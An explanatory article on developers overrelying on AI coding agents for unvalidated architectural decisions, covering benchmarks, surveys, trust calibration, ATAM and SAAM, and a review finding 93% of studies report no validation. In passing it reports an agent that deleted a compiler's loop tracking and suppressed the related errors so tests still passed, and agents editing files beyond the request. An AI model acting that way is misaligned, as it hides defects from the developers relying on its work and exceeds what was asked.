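# Overreliance on AI coding assistants and unvalidated architectural decisions

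## Background: architectural decisions, coding agents and overreliance

AI coding assistants range from programs that complete the line a developer is typing to coding agents, which plan a task, edit many files, run commands and repeat until the task is done. An agent that builds a whole application also decides much of its design, including which database holds the data, how users log in and where the program runs. Developers can accept these choices without examining them. Overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuitable, is hard to spot in design decisions because a badly designed program often works well at first.

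### Architectural decisions

Software architecture consists of the design decisions that determine a system's main parts, how those parts depend on each other and how a team deploys them, and that are costly to change later. Each of these is an architectural decision, even if nobody recorded it or noticed making it. In *What is Software Architecture?*, Bass, Clements and Kazman define an architecture as the structures a person needs in order to reason about the system, with their elements, relations and properties. In *Handbook of Software Architecture*, Grady Booch defines it through decisions and measures the significance of a decision by the cost of changing it. Booch's measure is more useful for judging what an AI tool has done, because anyone can apply it to a finished program. Booch also considers most architectures emergent and only some intentional.

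*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, lightly adapted here, in which a developer asks an agent for "a to-do app with login" and soon has a working app. The developer didn't specify its database, authentication scheme or deployment target. Suppose the agent picked SQLite, a database that keeps everything in one file; a login token that lasts thirty days and can't be cancelled early; and a single rented server. The same request could describe a personal project or an app for a hospital group with forty thousand staff. These defaults are sensible for the personal project but poor for the hospital group, where several servers would need to write to the same data and a security officer would want to lock out a stolen account at once.

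Architectural decisions are harder to change later than many other choices in the app, such as the colour of a button, which anyone can change in a minute. Replacing the database after a year of use means moving live data and rewriting the code that reads and writes it, probably while people are using the app.

According to Konrad and colleagues, such decisions differ from the ones people make in that they arrive together in a single interaction, take seconds where a team might deliberate for days, and leave no record of the reasons. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) had already proposed a remedy for missing reasons, the architecture decision record (ADR). An ADR is a text file of a page or two that sits beside the code and has five parts: a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. An ADR for the to-do app might give the context as "one user,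 one server, no budget" and list a consequence that would be enough to warn the hospital group: a second server will require a different database.

Cognitect was concerned with newcomers to a project, who can only blindly accept or blindly change an old decision if they don't know its rationale. Either may do damage. A developer using an agent is in the same position on the first day of their own project. ADRs could help, but Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, note that they are rare in open-source software and that much knowledge of a system's architecture exists only in developers' heads. An agent begins each session without that knowledge unless someone supplies it.

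### Testing code and validating a design

A test runs some code and compares the result with an expected one. For the to-do app, a test might add a task, log out, log in again and look for the task. Validation checks, by analysis, measurement or trial, whether a design meets the system's needs and quality goals. It judges the design by quality attributes, such as security, speed or ease of change. To validate the to-do app for the hospital group, someone would have to simulate forty thousand users, work through what happens when a thief copies a login token, and estimate the work of adding a server. The app could fail all three checks even if it passed every test.

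Several benchmarks from 2026 separate the two activities on real code, though mostly at a smaller scale than a choice of database. Each repair task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes with an engineering requirement and two reference repairs, one that passes the functional test but breaks the requirement, and one that satisfies both. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,787 design constraints from code-review discussions in six open-source projects, linked them to 495 issues, and had agents fix the issues. In the better-known of their two sets of issues, 70 to 76% of the agents' patches passed the tests, while rates of design satisfaction ranged from 33 to 50%. In most settings the two outcomes had no statistically significant association, and Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, never rose above 0.11.

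That study used a language model as the judge, which leaves room for error, and agents have improved since. But using a better model helped little within the study. On the harder set of issues, design satisfaction varied by no more than 12 percentage points across models whose pass rates differed widely.

Yu and colleagues also describe a case from Django, a popular web framework, that shows how late the consequences of a fix can appear. After someone reported that a database operation produced duplicates, a contributor added a one-word fix, `distinct()`, and the project accepted it quickly because every test passed. Developers later saw that the fix misbehaved with PostgreSQL, one of the databases that Django applications use, and reverted it. The issue then stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three possible solutions and chose a different fix. When Yu and colleagues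 gave the issue to an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it produced the same `distinct()` call and again passed every test.

Some faults do no harm until somebody tries to build on the code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of software that evolves over many steps, describes an agent that deleted a compiler function for tracking whether code was inside a loop and suppressed the related error messages everywhere. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere caught the error, but future work on that part of the compiler would lack the loop tracking it needed. This case was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how common such damage is.

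More tests would help, up to a point. Yu and colleagues argue that design constraints are hard to test because a team can honour the same decision through quite different code. *SWE-Gate* is a partial answer, since each of its requirements comes with a test that a computer can run. A machine can often check a need once someone has stated it precisely, but not a need that nobody has stated. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a user gives an agent a task, the agent produces a clean patch that passes the tests, and an expert in the field then recognises that the patch breaks a policy that was never in the repository. The hospital's rule about stolen accounts is one such unstated need. Even a highly skilled agent could not infer it from "a to-do app with login", although a good agent might ask about such rules.

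### From line completion to whole systems

In 2022 the typical assistant completed a line of code, so it had almost no influence on architecture. Konrad and colleagues write that by 2024 tools were editing several files at once, which shifted the boundaries between modules. In their account, agents that could set up an entire project from one prompt arrived in 2025, followed by groups of agents that divide the work among themselves. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, divides the same history into two waves. The first brought completion and single answers, and the second brought agents that search a codebase, run the tests and repair their own failures.

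Developers have adopted AI tools quickly. In 2023, 44% of developers in Stack Overflow's annual survey used AI tools of any kind, according to its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that between May and July 2026, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 developers and weighted the answers to match the world's developer population. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives a lower figure for April, when 37% of respondents used agents daily at work, up from 14% in 2025. Growth over the spring may explain some of the gap, but the two firms also surveyed different people. In the April survey, architects, whose job is to make architectural decisions, were heavier users than developers, at 52% against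 40%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that by October, 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so every day.

Developers also let agents write much of their code. In JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), respondents estimated that agents had fully written an average of about 47% of their code in the previous month, and about 22% put the share above 80%. Respondents answered from memory in broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to more than 100%.

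Public code gives a cruder but independent picture. Ghimire and Damian cite an estimate that 22 to 29% of active projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, showed traces of agents by early 2026. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an index kept by a small firm, found traces of agents in 32.5% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) it had sampled up to late September 2026. Both counts miss agent work that leaves no trace. All of these figures measure use or lines of code, and nobody has counted how many architectural decisions agents now make.

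### Overreliance, underreliance and calibrated trust

Concern about people relying too much on machines long predates coding agents. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the modern vocabulary to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures. In current terms, a person overrelies when they accept incorrect advice and underrelies when they reject correct advice. Overreliance is usually unintentional. One common source is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it.

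*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. A developer with a deadline, for example, may rely on a tool they do not much trust. The usual goal is calibrated trust, which *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) describes as reliance that matches the system's actual reliability. Heavy use can therefore be appropriate if the tool is good and the user knows where it fails.

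For example, suppose an agent makes 100 architectural proposals, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not, and the developer accepts 92 of them.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is 92%. Overreliance is the share of unsound proposals that the developer accepted, 16 out of 20, or 80%. Underreliance is the share of sound proposals that the developer rejected, 4 out of 80, or 5%. The developer was only slightly more likely to accept a sound proposal (95%) than an unsound one (80%).

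Acceptance rates alone do not measure overreliance, even across thousands of decisions. The acceptance rate in this example would still be 92% if the agent had made only 8 unsound proposals and the developer had rejected exactly those, but overreliance would be zero. If the agent had made 20 unsound proposals and the developer had rejected 8 sound ones instead, overreliance would be 100%. Lowering the acceptance rate does not solve the problem by itself. A developer who tossed a coin over each proposal would cut overreliance to about 50%, but would also reject about half of the sound proposals.

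The calculation requires the column totals, so somebody has to know which proposals are unsound. An experimenter can plant the errors in a laboratory, but in a real project, finding out whether the to-do app's database was a bad choice requires the validation that the developer may have skipped.

Raees and Papangelis also note that agreement with an AI does not show that the AI influenced the decision. A developer who would have picked SQLite anyway has not meaningfully relied on the agent. Most of the 22 experiments they reviewed addressed this by recording decisions in more than one step. But 20 of the 22 used novices, and the tasks came largely from education, business and leisure, so the methods have been tested little on experienced engineers making design decisions.

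### Three claims to keep apart

Warnings about unvalidated architecture tend to bundle together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

Konrad and colleagues write that almost no one reviews agents' choices as architectural decisions, but theirs is a position paper and did not measure reviewing. Most of the software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) rejected the idea of deploying AI-written code without review. Both could be right, since a person can read every line of a to-do app and never consider whether it should use SQLite. The answer also depends on what people count as checking. Among 527 accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected from scientists who program, over half mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person.

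The claim that researchers do not check rests on a literature review, which found that 93% of studies of generative AI for software architecture report no validation of the outputs. Even if all of those studies skipped validation, that would not show whether developers check AI outputs at work.

The claim of harm is that systems end up slower, less secure or harder to change because nobody examined a decision. A lack of checking is not enough to show this, because an unexamined decision can be a good one, as 80 of the 100 were in the example. People also make bad decisions without agents, as the Django project learned from its own contributors. Evidence of harm therefore has to include some comparison with what people would have built without the tool.

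## Tool analyses and generation tests: how coding agents come to make architectural decisions

Konrad and colleagues surveyed six tools, including Anthropic's agent Claude Code and the AI code editor Cursor, and identified five mechanisms by which coding agents make architectural decisions: model selection, task decomposition, default configuration, scaffolding and integration protocols. They give no measurements for these mechanisms, but other researchers have since produced figures relevant to some of them.

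### Five mechanisms

Choosing a model is an architectural decision because different models build different things from the same request. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 open requests, such as "i need a database, what should i use", across four starter projects and three models. In a project that used the web framework Next.js, Prisma, a library that connects a program to its database, made up 79% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's picks. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a newer rival. A developer who only upgraded the model would have got a different data layer. Such reversals were uncommon, though, and within comparable projects all three models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories. Ong and Vikati used Claude Code itself to extract the choices from the answers, and their firm, Amplifying, sells this kind of analysis to tool vendors.

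Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeats the prompts with two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When asked to add caching (keeping copies of data that is slow to fetch), Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, but Fable 5 did in 57% of its picks. A cache in one program's memory suits a single server, but with several servers, each keeps its own copy and users may see conflicting data. All 16 of Fable 5's home-made caches came with a note naming Redis, an established caching product, as the later replacement. These notes qualify Konrad and colleagues' claim that agents leave no record of their reasons, although only about a third of Fable 5's custom builds overall came with a named replacement.

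The model also seems to matter more than the software around it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on 500 repair tasks. Agents with the same model agreed on 85 to 93% of outcomes whatever the framework, compared with 47 to 88% for agents with the same framework but different models. These figures measure whether agents solved the same tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about architectural decisions.

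How a task is divided among agents affects where the module boundaries fall. Claude Code can assign parts of a job to sub-agents that each work on certain files, and Cursor can run several agents on separate copies of the code. If one agent builds a to-do app's login and another its task list, the app will probably end up with a module for each and whatever interface the agents settled on. Konrad and colleagues infer this from how the tools work. They did not compare versions of the same system built by one agent and by several.

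Developers can write context files to restrict a coding agent, but without them the agent falls back on whatever was common in its training data. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack* adds other influences, including the project's environment and the user's settings, and argues that the tools' built-in system prompts contribute little. Ong and Vikati found a recognisable set of defaults, with GitHub Actions accounting for 94% of picks for automated builds and Stripe for 91% of picks for payments. Recommendations also varied with the existing project. Claude Code always recommended the hosting service Vercel for the two JavaScript web apps but usually recommended Railway for the Python one. The defaults aren't necessarily bad, since a tool may be common in training data because it is good. In 136 of the 2,430 responses, or about 6%, Claude Code asked a question instead of choosing,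 for example about how many background jobs to expect.

With scaffolding, a template's author may have chosen the framework, database, login method and hosting before the user typed anything. Konrad and colleagues note that Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, which generate web apps from descriptions, all default to React, TypeScript and Tailwind. A shared set of tools lets developers move easily between projects, but one security flaw can then affect many of them.

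Integration protocols govern how the finished system connects to other services. Tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for finding and calling outside services, produce software whose connections follow that standard. Older tools write each connection directly into the code, which ties the program to the platform that generated it. In both cases the tool determines the integration architecture for the team.

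### Six couplings between prompt and infrastructure

Konrad and colleagues call the result "vibe architecting", meaning architecture shaped by natural-language prompts instead of deliberate, recorded design. The term extends "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's name for building software by describing it. The researchers apply it especially to programs that call a language model, such as customer-service chatbots, because the instructions to the model determine what other software the program needs. They traced six such couplings between instructions and software through the documentation of model providers and of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two libraries for building on language models.

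| What the prompt requires | What the program then needs | Likely to weaken as models improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a fixed format | Parser, validator, retries, fallback answer | Yes |
| Examples selected to suit each query | A bank of examples that the program can search by meaning | Yes |
| Calls to tools, such as an account lookup | Router, argument checks, error handling, a loop | No |
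| Reasoning in steps between tool calls | A record of the current state, checks on each step, time limits | No |
| Answers drawn from retrieved documents | A pipeline to split, index, search and rank documents | Yes |
| Input within a length limit | Summarising, filtering and extraction | Yes |

Konrad and colleagues call the four that may weaken "contingent" and the other two "fundamental". Fixed-format answers are contingent because a model that always returned valid output would need no validator or retries. Tool calls are fundamental because a model can only request a lookup, say of account 4711. However capable the model is, other software has to check the request, run the lookup, return the result and handle any failure.

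The split is less clear in practice. Tool calls will always need orchestration, but a provider could run it on its own servers, leaving the team less code to maintain. Some contingent couplings may also last. Konrad and colleagues expect ranking to stay useful when models can read much longer inputs, and filters to remain because of privacy and cost. They have not validated the catalogue empirically. They state that combining patterns multiplies their effects super-linearly, but elsewhere list this as an open question.

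### The three chatbots

To illustrate the couplings, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code, on its default settings, build three customer-service chatbots, each from a different prompt and with no shared context. All three used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to answer customers.

- The prompt to answer product questions from a FAQ produced 141 lines of code in 2 files.
- The prompt to return structured data, with a check on its format, produced 472 lines in 4 files. The additions included a routine for retrying failed requests and a fallback answer.
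- The prompt that gave the chatbot tools for searching a knowledge base, looking up an account and escalating to a person produced 827 lines in 6 files. It added a registry of tools, a loop of up to ten rounds and an SQLite database.

Konrad and colleagues conclude that wording alone produced structurally different systems for the same task, but their prompts asked for different features. A human programmer would also have written more code for a chatbot that can look up accounts than for one that reads from a FAQ. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts encoded architectural expectations and that they ran each prompt only once, and they describe the exercise as an illustration, not experimental proof.

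The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that a request for a feature can bring in infrastructure the user did not ask for and may not expect. The third prompt, as reported, names three tools and no database, so the agent decided both to store the conversation's state and to use SQLite for it. It added retries and a fallback to the second chatbot in much the same way. However, all three chatbots used the same web framework, Express, so that decision did not change with the prompt.

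### How much changes when nothing changes

Because each chatbot built only one program per prompt, some of the difference between them could also be due to chance. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compares seven programs that Claude Opus 4.6 built under identical settings. Their functional scores all fell between 38 and 42, but their structure varied in ways unrelated to those scores. Raising the model's reasoning effort narrowed the spread. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026), three attempts by Claude Code at the same tasks showed almost no agreement on which outside packages the program needed. A security team that approved the packages in one version would have to repeat the review for the next.

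Other tests found much more consistency, probably because they left the agent less to decide. Ong and Vikati asked for one choice inside an existing project. When they repeated a prompt three times with the same model and project, Claude Code chose the same tool all three times in 73% of cases. *AfterVibe* (2026) regenerated 72 code changes, three times each, from the same starting code and written specification, and found an average text similarity of 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical.

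However, consistency does not guarantee quality. In *AfterVibe*, pairs of attempts that both failed their tests were nearly as similar (0.86) as pairs that both passed (0.89), because gaps in a specification repeatedly led the agent to the same wrong solution. A developer who checks a design by generating it twice may get the same mistake both times.

None of these tests repeated the chatbot prompts, so nobody knows how much the line counts would vary between runs.

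### The same requirements under different instructions

To test the effect of wording, Ong and Vikati phrased each request in five ways while keeping the requirements fixed. Rephrasing changed the top tool in about 24% of cases, though some of that is probably chance, since identical prompts also gave varying answers.

Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, tested the effect of structure more directly. Claude Opus 4.8 made sixty successive changes to a sample web application for a veterinary clinic, each adding or revising a business rule for registering pet owners. One version of the application used Spring, a popular Java framework in which a rule is a statement that the agent can put almost anywhere in the relevant code. The other used OfficeFloor, in which a rule is a new small function and a new link in a graph of functions.

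The agent worked under four instruction conditions, with ten runs of each on each version:

- the change request alone
- the request plus a paragraph asking for well-structured code
- the request plus an automated quality check, which called for one round of restructuring if a change scored badly
- the request plus the formula behind that score

The instructions had little effect on how much complexity the program contained. On the three measures Sagenschneider reports, the complexity added by the sixty rules varied by 21 to 29% within each version, even with a fifth condition included. The chatbot code grew almost sixfold. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that most of the chatbots' growth came from the extra features, not the wording.

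Instructions did affect where the complexity went. For each measure, Sagenschneider calculated a spread across the four conditions:

spread = (highest condition average − lowest condition average) ÷ mean of the condition averages

One measure was the share of all changes that were in a single file. In the Spring version, it was 34% with the request alone and 12% with the formula, and the spread was 110%. In the OfficeFloor version, the spread was 11%, so prompting had ten times as large an effect on this measure in Spring. The ratio of Spring's spread to OfficeFloor's ranged from 2.7 to 10.0 across eleven measures of arrangement, and for ten of them the 95% confidence interval was entirely above 1. Across six measures of amount, the ratio ranged from 0.6 to 1.1. The effect of prompting on structure therefore depended heavily on the architecture the agent was changing.

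That result has a serious confound. The OfficeFloor version came with a standing guide containing instructions to write small functions with one responsibility each, while the Spring guide contained only instructions to follow ordinary Spring conventions. OfficeFloor's stability might therefore be another effect of instructions. Sagenschneider, who created and maintains OfficeFloor, acknowledges both the confound and his conflict of interest, and plans a replication with a less prescriptive guide and a third framework. The eleven measures also show the effect at its strongest. Across all 200 measures that Sagenschneider could compute, the median ratio was 1.38.

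In the fifth condition, a second agent reviewed each change for structure, and the first agent then revised its work. Only this condition substantially concentrated the OfficeFloor code, raising the share of changes in one file from 11% to 15%. A team that adds an AI reviewer may therefore be adding another source of architectural decisions.

Spreading the complexity more evenly brought no measurable benefit within the sixty changes. With all conditions pooled, a fresh agent recovered slightly more of the business rules from the Spring code, and each Spring change was 48 seconds faster and $0.15 cheaper. Nearly every change worked on its own, but the agent broke old rules as it added new ones, and instructions about structure made this worse. In the last twelve changes to the Spring version, 27% of code states passed every test so far with the request alone, compared with 3% with the formula.

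### Code that only looks modular

Dividing a program into modules is supposed to limit such damage, because developers can change the inside of one module without disturbing the others. Kravchuk-Kirilyuk, Graciolli and Amin (2025), in *The Modular Imperative*, found that generated code can have the files and interfaces of a modular design without this benefit. They asked Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4, for a mock blog dashboard and got a single file of 586 lines. Given the same prompt and a specification of the modules, Cursor produced separate components and about four times as much code, but no extra functionality. The components still had hidden dependencies, and developers would have had to synchronize duplicate copies of the sample data by hand.

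In another experiment, they asked for a statistics module in a to-do app of about 100 lines. The agent wrote a clean-looking separate module, but in one of two runs the module read the task store's private variables directly, although the store offered a public way to get the same information. The program works until a developer changes how the store keeps its tasks, perhaps by moving them into a database. Then the statistics break, even though the developer left the public interface unchanged.

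In another small test on the to-do app, limiting the scope of the request worked better than a general appeal to good design. Each prompt asked for the same feature, which was to let users filter tasks by any field. With no further instructions, the agent edited several files and turned the main one into a showcase of tests. Adding "Respect modularity" reduced the sprawl somewhat. When the prompt also said "Only implement what is explicitly requested", the agent changed one file and wrote a simple solution.

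These are anecdotes from an older model, with two runs of each to-do experiment. Graciolli's firm also makes Rubric, the specification tool that improved many of the results. The anecdotes do show that a reviewer can't judge modularity from the file layout and has to look at the dependencies.

### What happens over repeated changes

Agents in most benchmarks work on code that people designed, so the agents' own early decisions don't affect their later work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead divides 36 problems into 196 checkpoints, and at each one the agent extends its own earlier code without seeing the hidden tests or the previous conversation. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files, then adds other languages, structural search and automatic fixes. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much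 of it later.

The main structural measure is erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its line count, and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and two with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 200 out of 250, or 80%.

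Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5, and Kimi K2.6. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of writing a shared helper. No model solved a whole problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test so far at 14.8% of checkpoints.

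The average erosion was 0.34 in 473 open-source Python repositories, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code, and it rose over time in 53% of the repositories. This is useful context but not a controlled comparison, because no human programmers attempted the same problems and a checkpoint is not equivalent to a commit. The agents' basic prompt also did not ask for maintainable code, and no person reviewed or restructured the code as a team might in a real repository.

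Erosion is an imperfect measure of architecture too. It measures complexity within functions, not the dependencies between modules. Sagenschneider objects that it cannot distinguish a function that has accumulated unrelated rules from one that contains a single difficult algorithm. In Sagenschneider's test, erosion in the Spring version averaged only 0.09 after sixty changes when the agent was given only the request. The different language and model may explain some of the gap, as may the well-organised application that the agent started from.

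Better prompts helped at the start. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a list of bad habits to avoid, which cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. Quality still declined as the work went on, except with GPT 5.4. GPT 5.5's pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Newer models have improved unevenly. In late November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate on Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, at 16.3%. That run's score for redundant code was 0.16, below the human repositories' average of 0.19, but its erosion was 0.56, slightly worse than GPT 5.5's. All three of the newer models listed at two reasoning effort levels had lower erosion at the higher level. For Claude Opus 5.5, erosion was 0.50 at the higher level, down from 0.70, but the cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17 and the pass rate fell from 14.3% to 12.8%.

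## Literature reviews: what the finding that 93% of studies report no validation means

The 93% figure comes from *Generative AI for software architecture. Applications, challenges, and future directions* (Esposito, Li and colleagues, 2025), a literature review in the *Journal of Systems and Software*. The review covered 46 research papers and industry publications and looked for the method each had used to validate the AI's output. It found none in 43 of them. According to the abstract, rigorous testing of the outputs "was typically missing from the studies". The count is correct, but many of those 43 did evaluate the AI in some way, without analyzing the architecture itself.

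### How 1,054 items became 46

The review covers academic papers and grey literature, such as blog posts and company reports. Esposito and colleagues searched Google, Google Scholar and Bing for grey literature in September 2024, and four academic databases (ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Scopus and Web of Science) in February 2025. An item's title or abstract had to mention software architecture or design, and also either generative AI or a model such as GPT or Claude. They excluded anything from before 15 March 2022, which they give as the release date of GPT-3.5.

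The searches returned 621 academic papers and 433 items of grey literature. Two people judged each one, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers excluded all but 45 papers and 77 grey items based on titles and abstracts, then excluded most of those after reading them in full. They then followed citations to and from the papers they had kept, which supplied more than half of the academic papers in the final set. Two papers failed a quality checklist, leaving 37 academic papers and 9 grey items. These numbers come from the March 2025 preprint. Elsewhere, it gives the split as 36 and 10 or 38 and 8, but the total is always 46.

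| Validation method | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None reported | 43 | 93% |
| ATAM | 1 | 2% |
| SAAM | 1 | 2% |
| Static analysis | 1 | 2% |

The study that used static analysis, which examines code without running it, had ChatGPT answer questions about an existing system, so there was no new design to validate. Esposito and colleagues class the ATAM study as a vision paper, which mainly proposes future research. The SAAM study, in which ChatGPT helped people design an architecture from requirements, is therefore the clearest case of validation in the set.

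### How SAAM and ATAM work

In both methods, people test an architecture against concrete scenarios before anyone commits to it. The Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM) is the older and simpler of the two, and mainly concerns how easily people can change a system. Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, break it into phases that amount to the following steps:

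1. The architect describes the system's components and connections, and asks the customer about anything missing or unclear until the description is complete.
2. The people with a stake in the system list scenarios, meaning uses or changes they expect in future.
3. The evaluators label each scenario direct if the architecture already supports it, or indirect if someone would have to change the architecture. For an indirect scenario they also estimate the effort and name the components affected.
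4. They look for components that several indirect scenarios would change, which may be doing too many jobs.
5. They sum up the architecture's strengths and weaknesses and recommend changes.

For the to-do app, "let users sort tasks by date" would probably be direct. "Run the app on two servers" and "keep deleted tasks for seven years" would be indirect, and both would affect the code that stores data.

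The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) builds on SAAM and weighs several quality attributes against each other. The people who need the system first state their goals. An evaluation team turns these into a utility tree, which branches from broad attributes such as security into specific scenarios. Each scenario has a stimulus, such as a server failure, and a response that someone can measure. The team ranks the scenarios, works out how the architecture would handle the important ones, and sorts what it learns into four kinds of finding:

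- A risk is a decision that could cause harm if nobody addresses it.
- A non-risk is a decision that holds up under the analysis.
- A sensitivity point is a decision that strongly affects whether the system can satisfy a particular scenario.
- A tradeoff point is a decision that helps one quality attribute and hurts another.

Kakran and colleagues note that both methods take many people several days, and that organisations often skip them for that reason. Teams were skipping formal evaluation long before they had AI tools, and Esposito and colleagues offer no comparison with architecture research that doesn't involve AI.

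### ATAM applied to the agent's choice of SQLite

A short ATAM for the hospital group's to-do app shows what such an evaluation could add. The agent had chosen SQLite, a single server and a thirty-day login token. The hospital's needs below are invented.

| Attribute | Scenario | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | At a shift change, 4,000 staff each save three changes within ten minutes, and every save finishes within a second | High | Medium |
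| Availability | The server fails at night, and staff can use the app again within a minute with no saved tasks lost | High | High |
| Security | Someone reports a stolen account, and a security officer locks it within a minute | High | Medium |

The performance scenario involves 12,000 saves in 600 seconds, or 20 per second. SQLite allows only one write to its file at a time, so the saves queue. If each takes 5 milliseconds, the database can manage about 200 per second, and SQLite is a non-risk. If the app holds each write open for 50 milliseconds, the limit drops to 20 per second, and any burst above the average will create a backlog. The length of a write is therefore a sensitivity point. If the hospital also wants an audit entry saved as part of every change, that would be a tradeoff point, because it would help security but lengthen each write.

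Availability is a clear risk, because the only copy of the data is on the machine that has failed. The team could move to a database such as PostgreSQL that can keep a live copy on a second server. Or it could keep SQLite and add a tool that continuously copies the file elsewhere, but then someone would have to time a recovery to check whether it takes less than a minute.

SQLite makes little difference to the security scenario. The app fails it because of the login token, which nobody can cancel early.

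On these figures, SQLite is fast enough for forty thousand staff, although a developer who worried about it would probably have guessed that it was too slow. The serious problem is what happens when the server fails. An ordinary test suite would be unlikely to reveal that, since the tests would run on one working server.

### What the 93% counts

Esposito and colleagues asked which "architectural analysis or modeling methods" the studies had used to validate AI outputs, so an answer had to be something like the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM). A study could therefore be counted among the 43 that reported no validation even if its researchers had scored a model's answers against a reference or asked engineers to rate them.

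Another review shows how much evaluation that question leaves out. In *Software Architecture Meets LLMs*, Schmid, Hey and colleagues (2025) searched 25 leading software engineering journals and conferences and kept 18 articles, 14 of which applied language models to architectural tasks. Of those 14, 64% used technical experiments, 43% used benchmarks and 29% used case studies, with some using more than one. Nine compared the model with another approach. The model did better in six, had mixed results in two and did worse in one.

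Seven of the 14 studies are also among the 46 that Esposito and colleagues reviewed, and all seven were classed as having no validation method. Schmid and colleagues record that at least two of them scored the model's output with standard measures of text quality. The two reviews are consistent because Schmid and colleagues counted any evaluation of the approach, while Esposito and colleagues counted analyses of the architecture.

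The text of the review behind the 93% figure supports this reading. In their discussion, Esposito and colleagues cite eight studies whose evaluations were shallow and needed to be broader, and all eight are among the 43. They also write that academic papers rigorously analyse the performance of language models through experiments and case studies. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract unless "testing" there means testing the architecture.

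ATAM would have been the wrong method for some of the 43. One study had a model extract the names of components from documents, and the natural check is to compare the model's answers with a correct list. The set also includes four blog posts, a YouTube video, two company white papers and a position paper, which may not have had any output to validate.

The figure stays high after allowing for these mismatches, and architecture analysis was rare even where it would have made sense. Without those eight publications, 35 of the remaining 38 (92%) have no validation method. The share is still 17 of 20 (85%) among studies that Esposito and colleagues classed as supporting architectural decisions or generating architectures, again excluding the blog posts, video and white papers.

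### Why matching a human decision is not enough

One of the 43 studies, *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?* (Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma, 2024), instead compared language models' decisions with ones people had written. The researchers collected 95 architecture decision records from five public sources, gave the models the context from each record, and asked for the decision. They scored the answers with four automatic measures and also read a sample themselves. Vaidhyanathan also co-wrote the 93% review, so the reviewers presumably knew about this evaluation and did not count it as architecture analysis.

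The study's main measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.849, when the models were given no examples. That doesn't mean 85% of its decisions were right. GPT-2, a much weaker model that often produced made-up content in this test, still scored 0.772.

ROUGE-1, another of the measures, makes the limitation easier to see because it only counts shared words. A common version is:

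score = 2 × shared words ÷ total words in both texts

Suppose the hospital's architects wrote "We will use PostgreSQL" and the model answered "We will use SQLite". Three of the four words in each sentence match, so the ROUGE-1 score is 0.75, even though the model picked the wrong database. The answer "PostgreSQL is the database we have chosen" gives the right decision but scores only 0.36. In the study, GPT-4 averaged 0.26 on ROUGE-1. BERTScore is less sensitive to differences in wording, but it also measures how closely an answer resembles the original.

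The original decision may also be poor. A model that reproduced a team's bad choice of database would score higher than one that suggested a better database. Dhar and colleagues do not claim to have tested whether the decisions would work. They conclude that the models can help architects write and document decisions but can't be left to make them alone.

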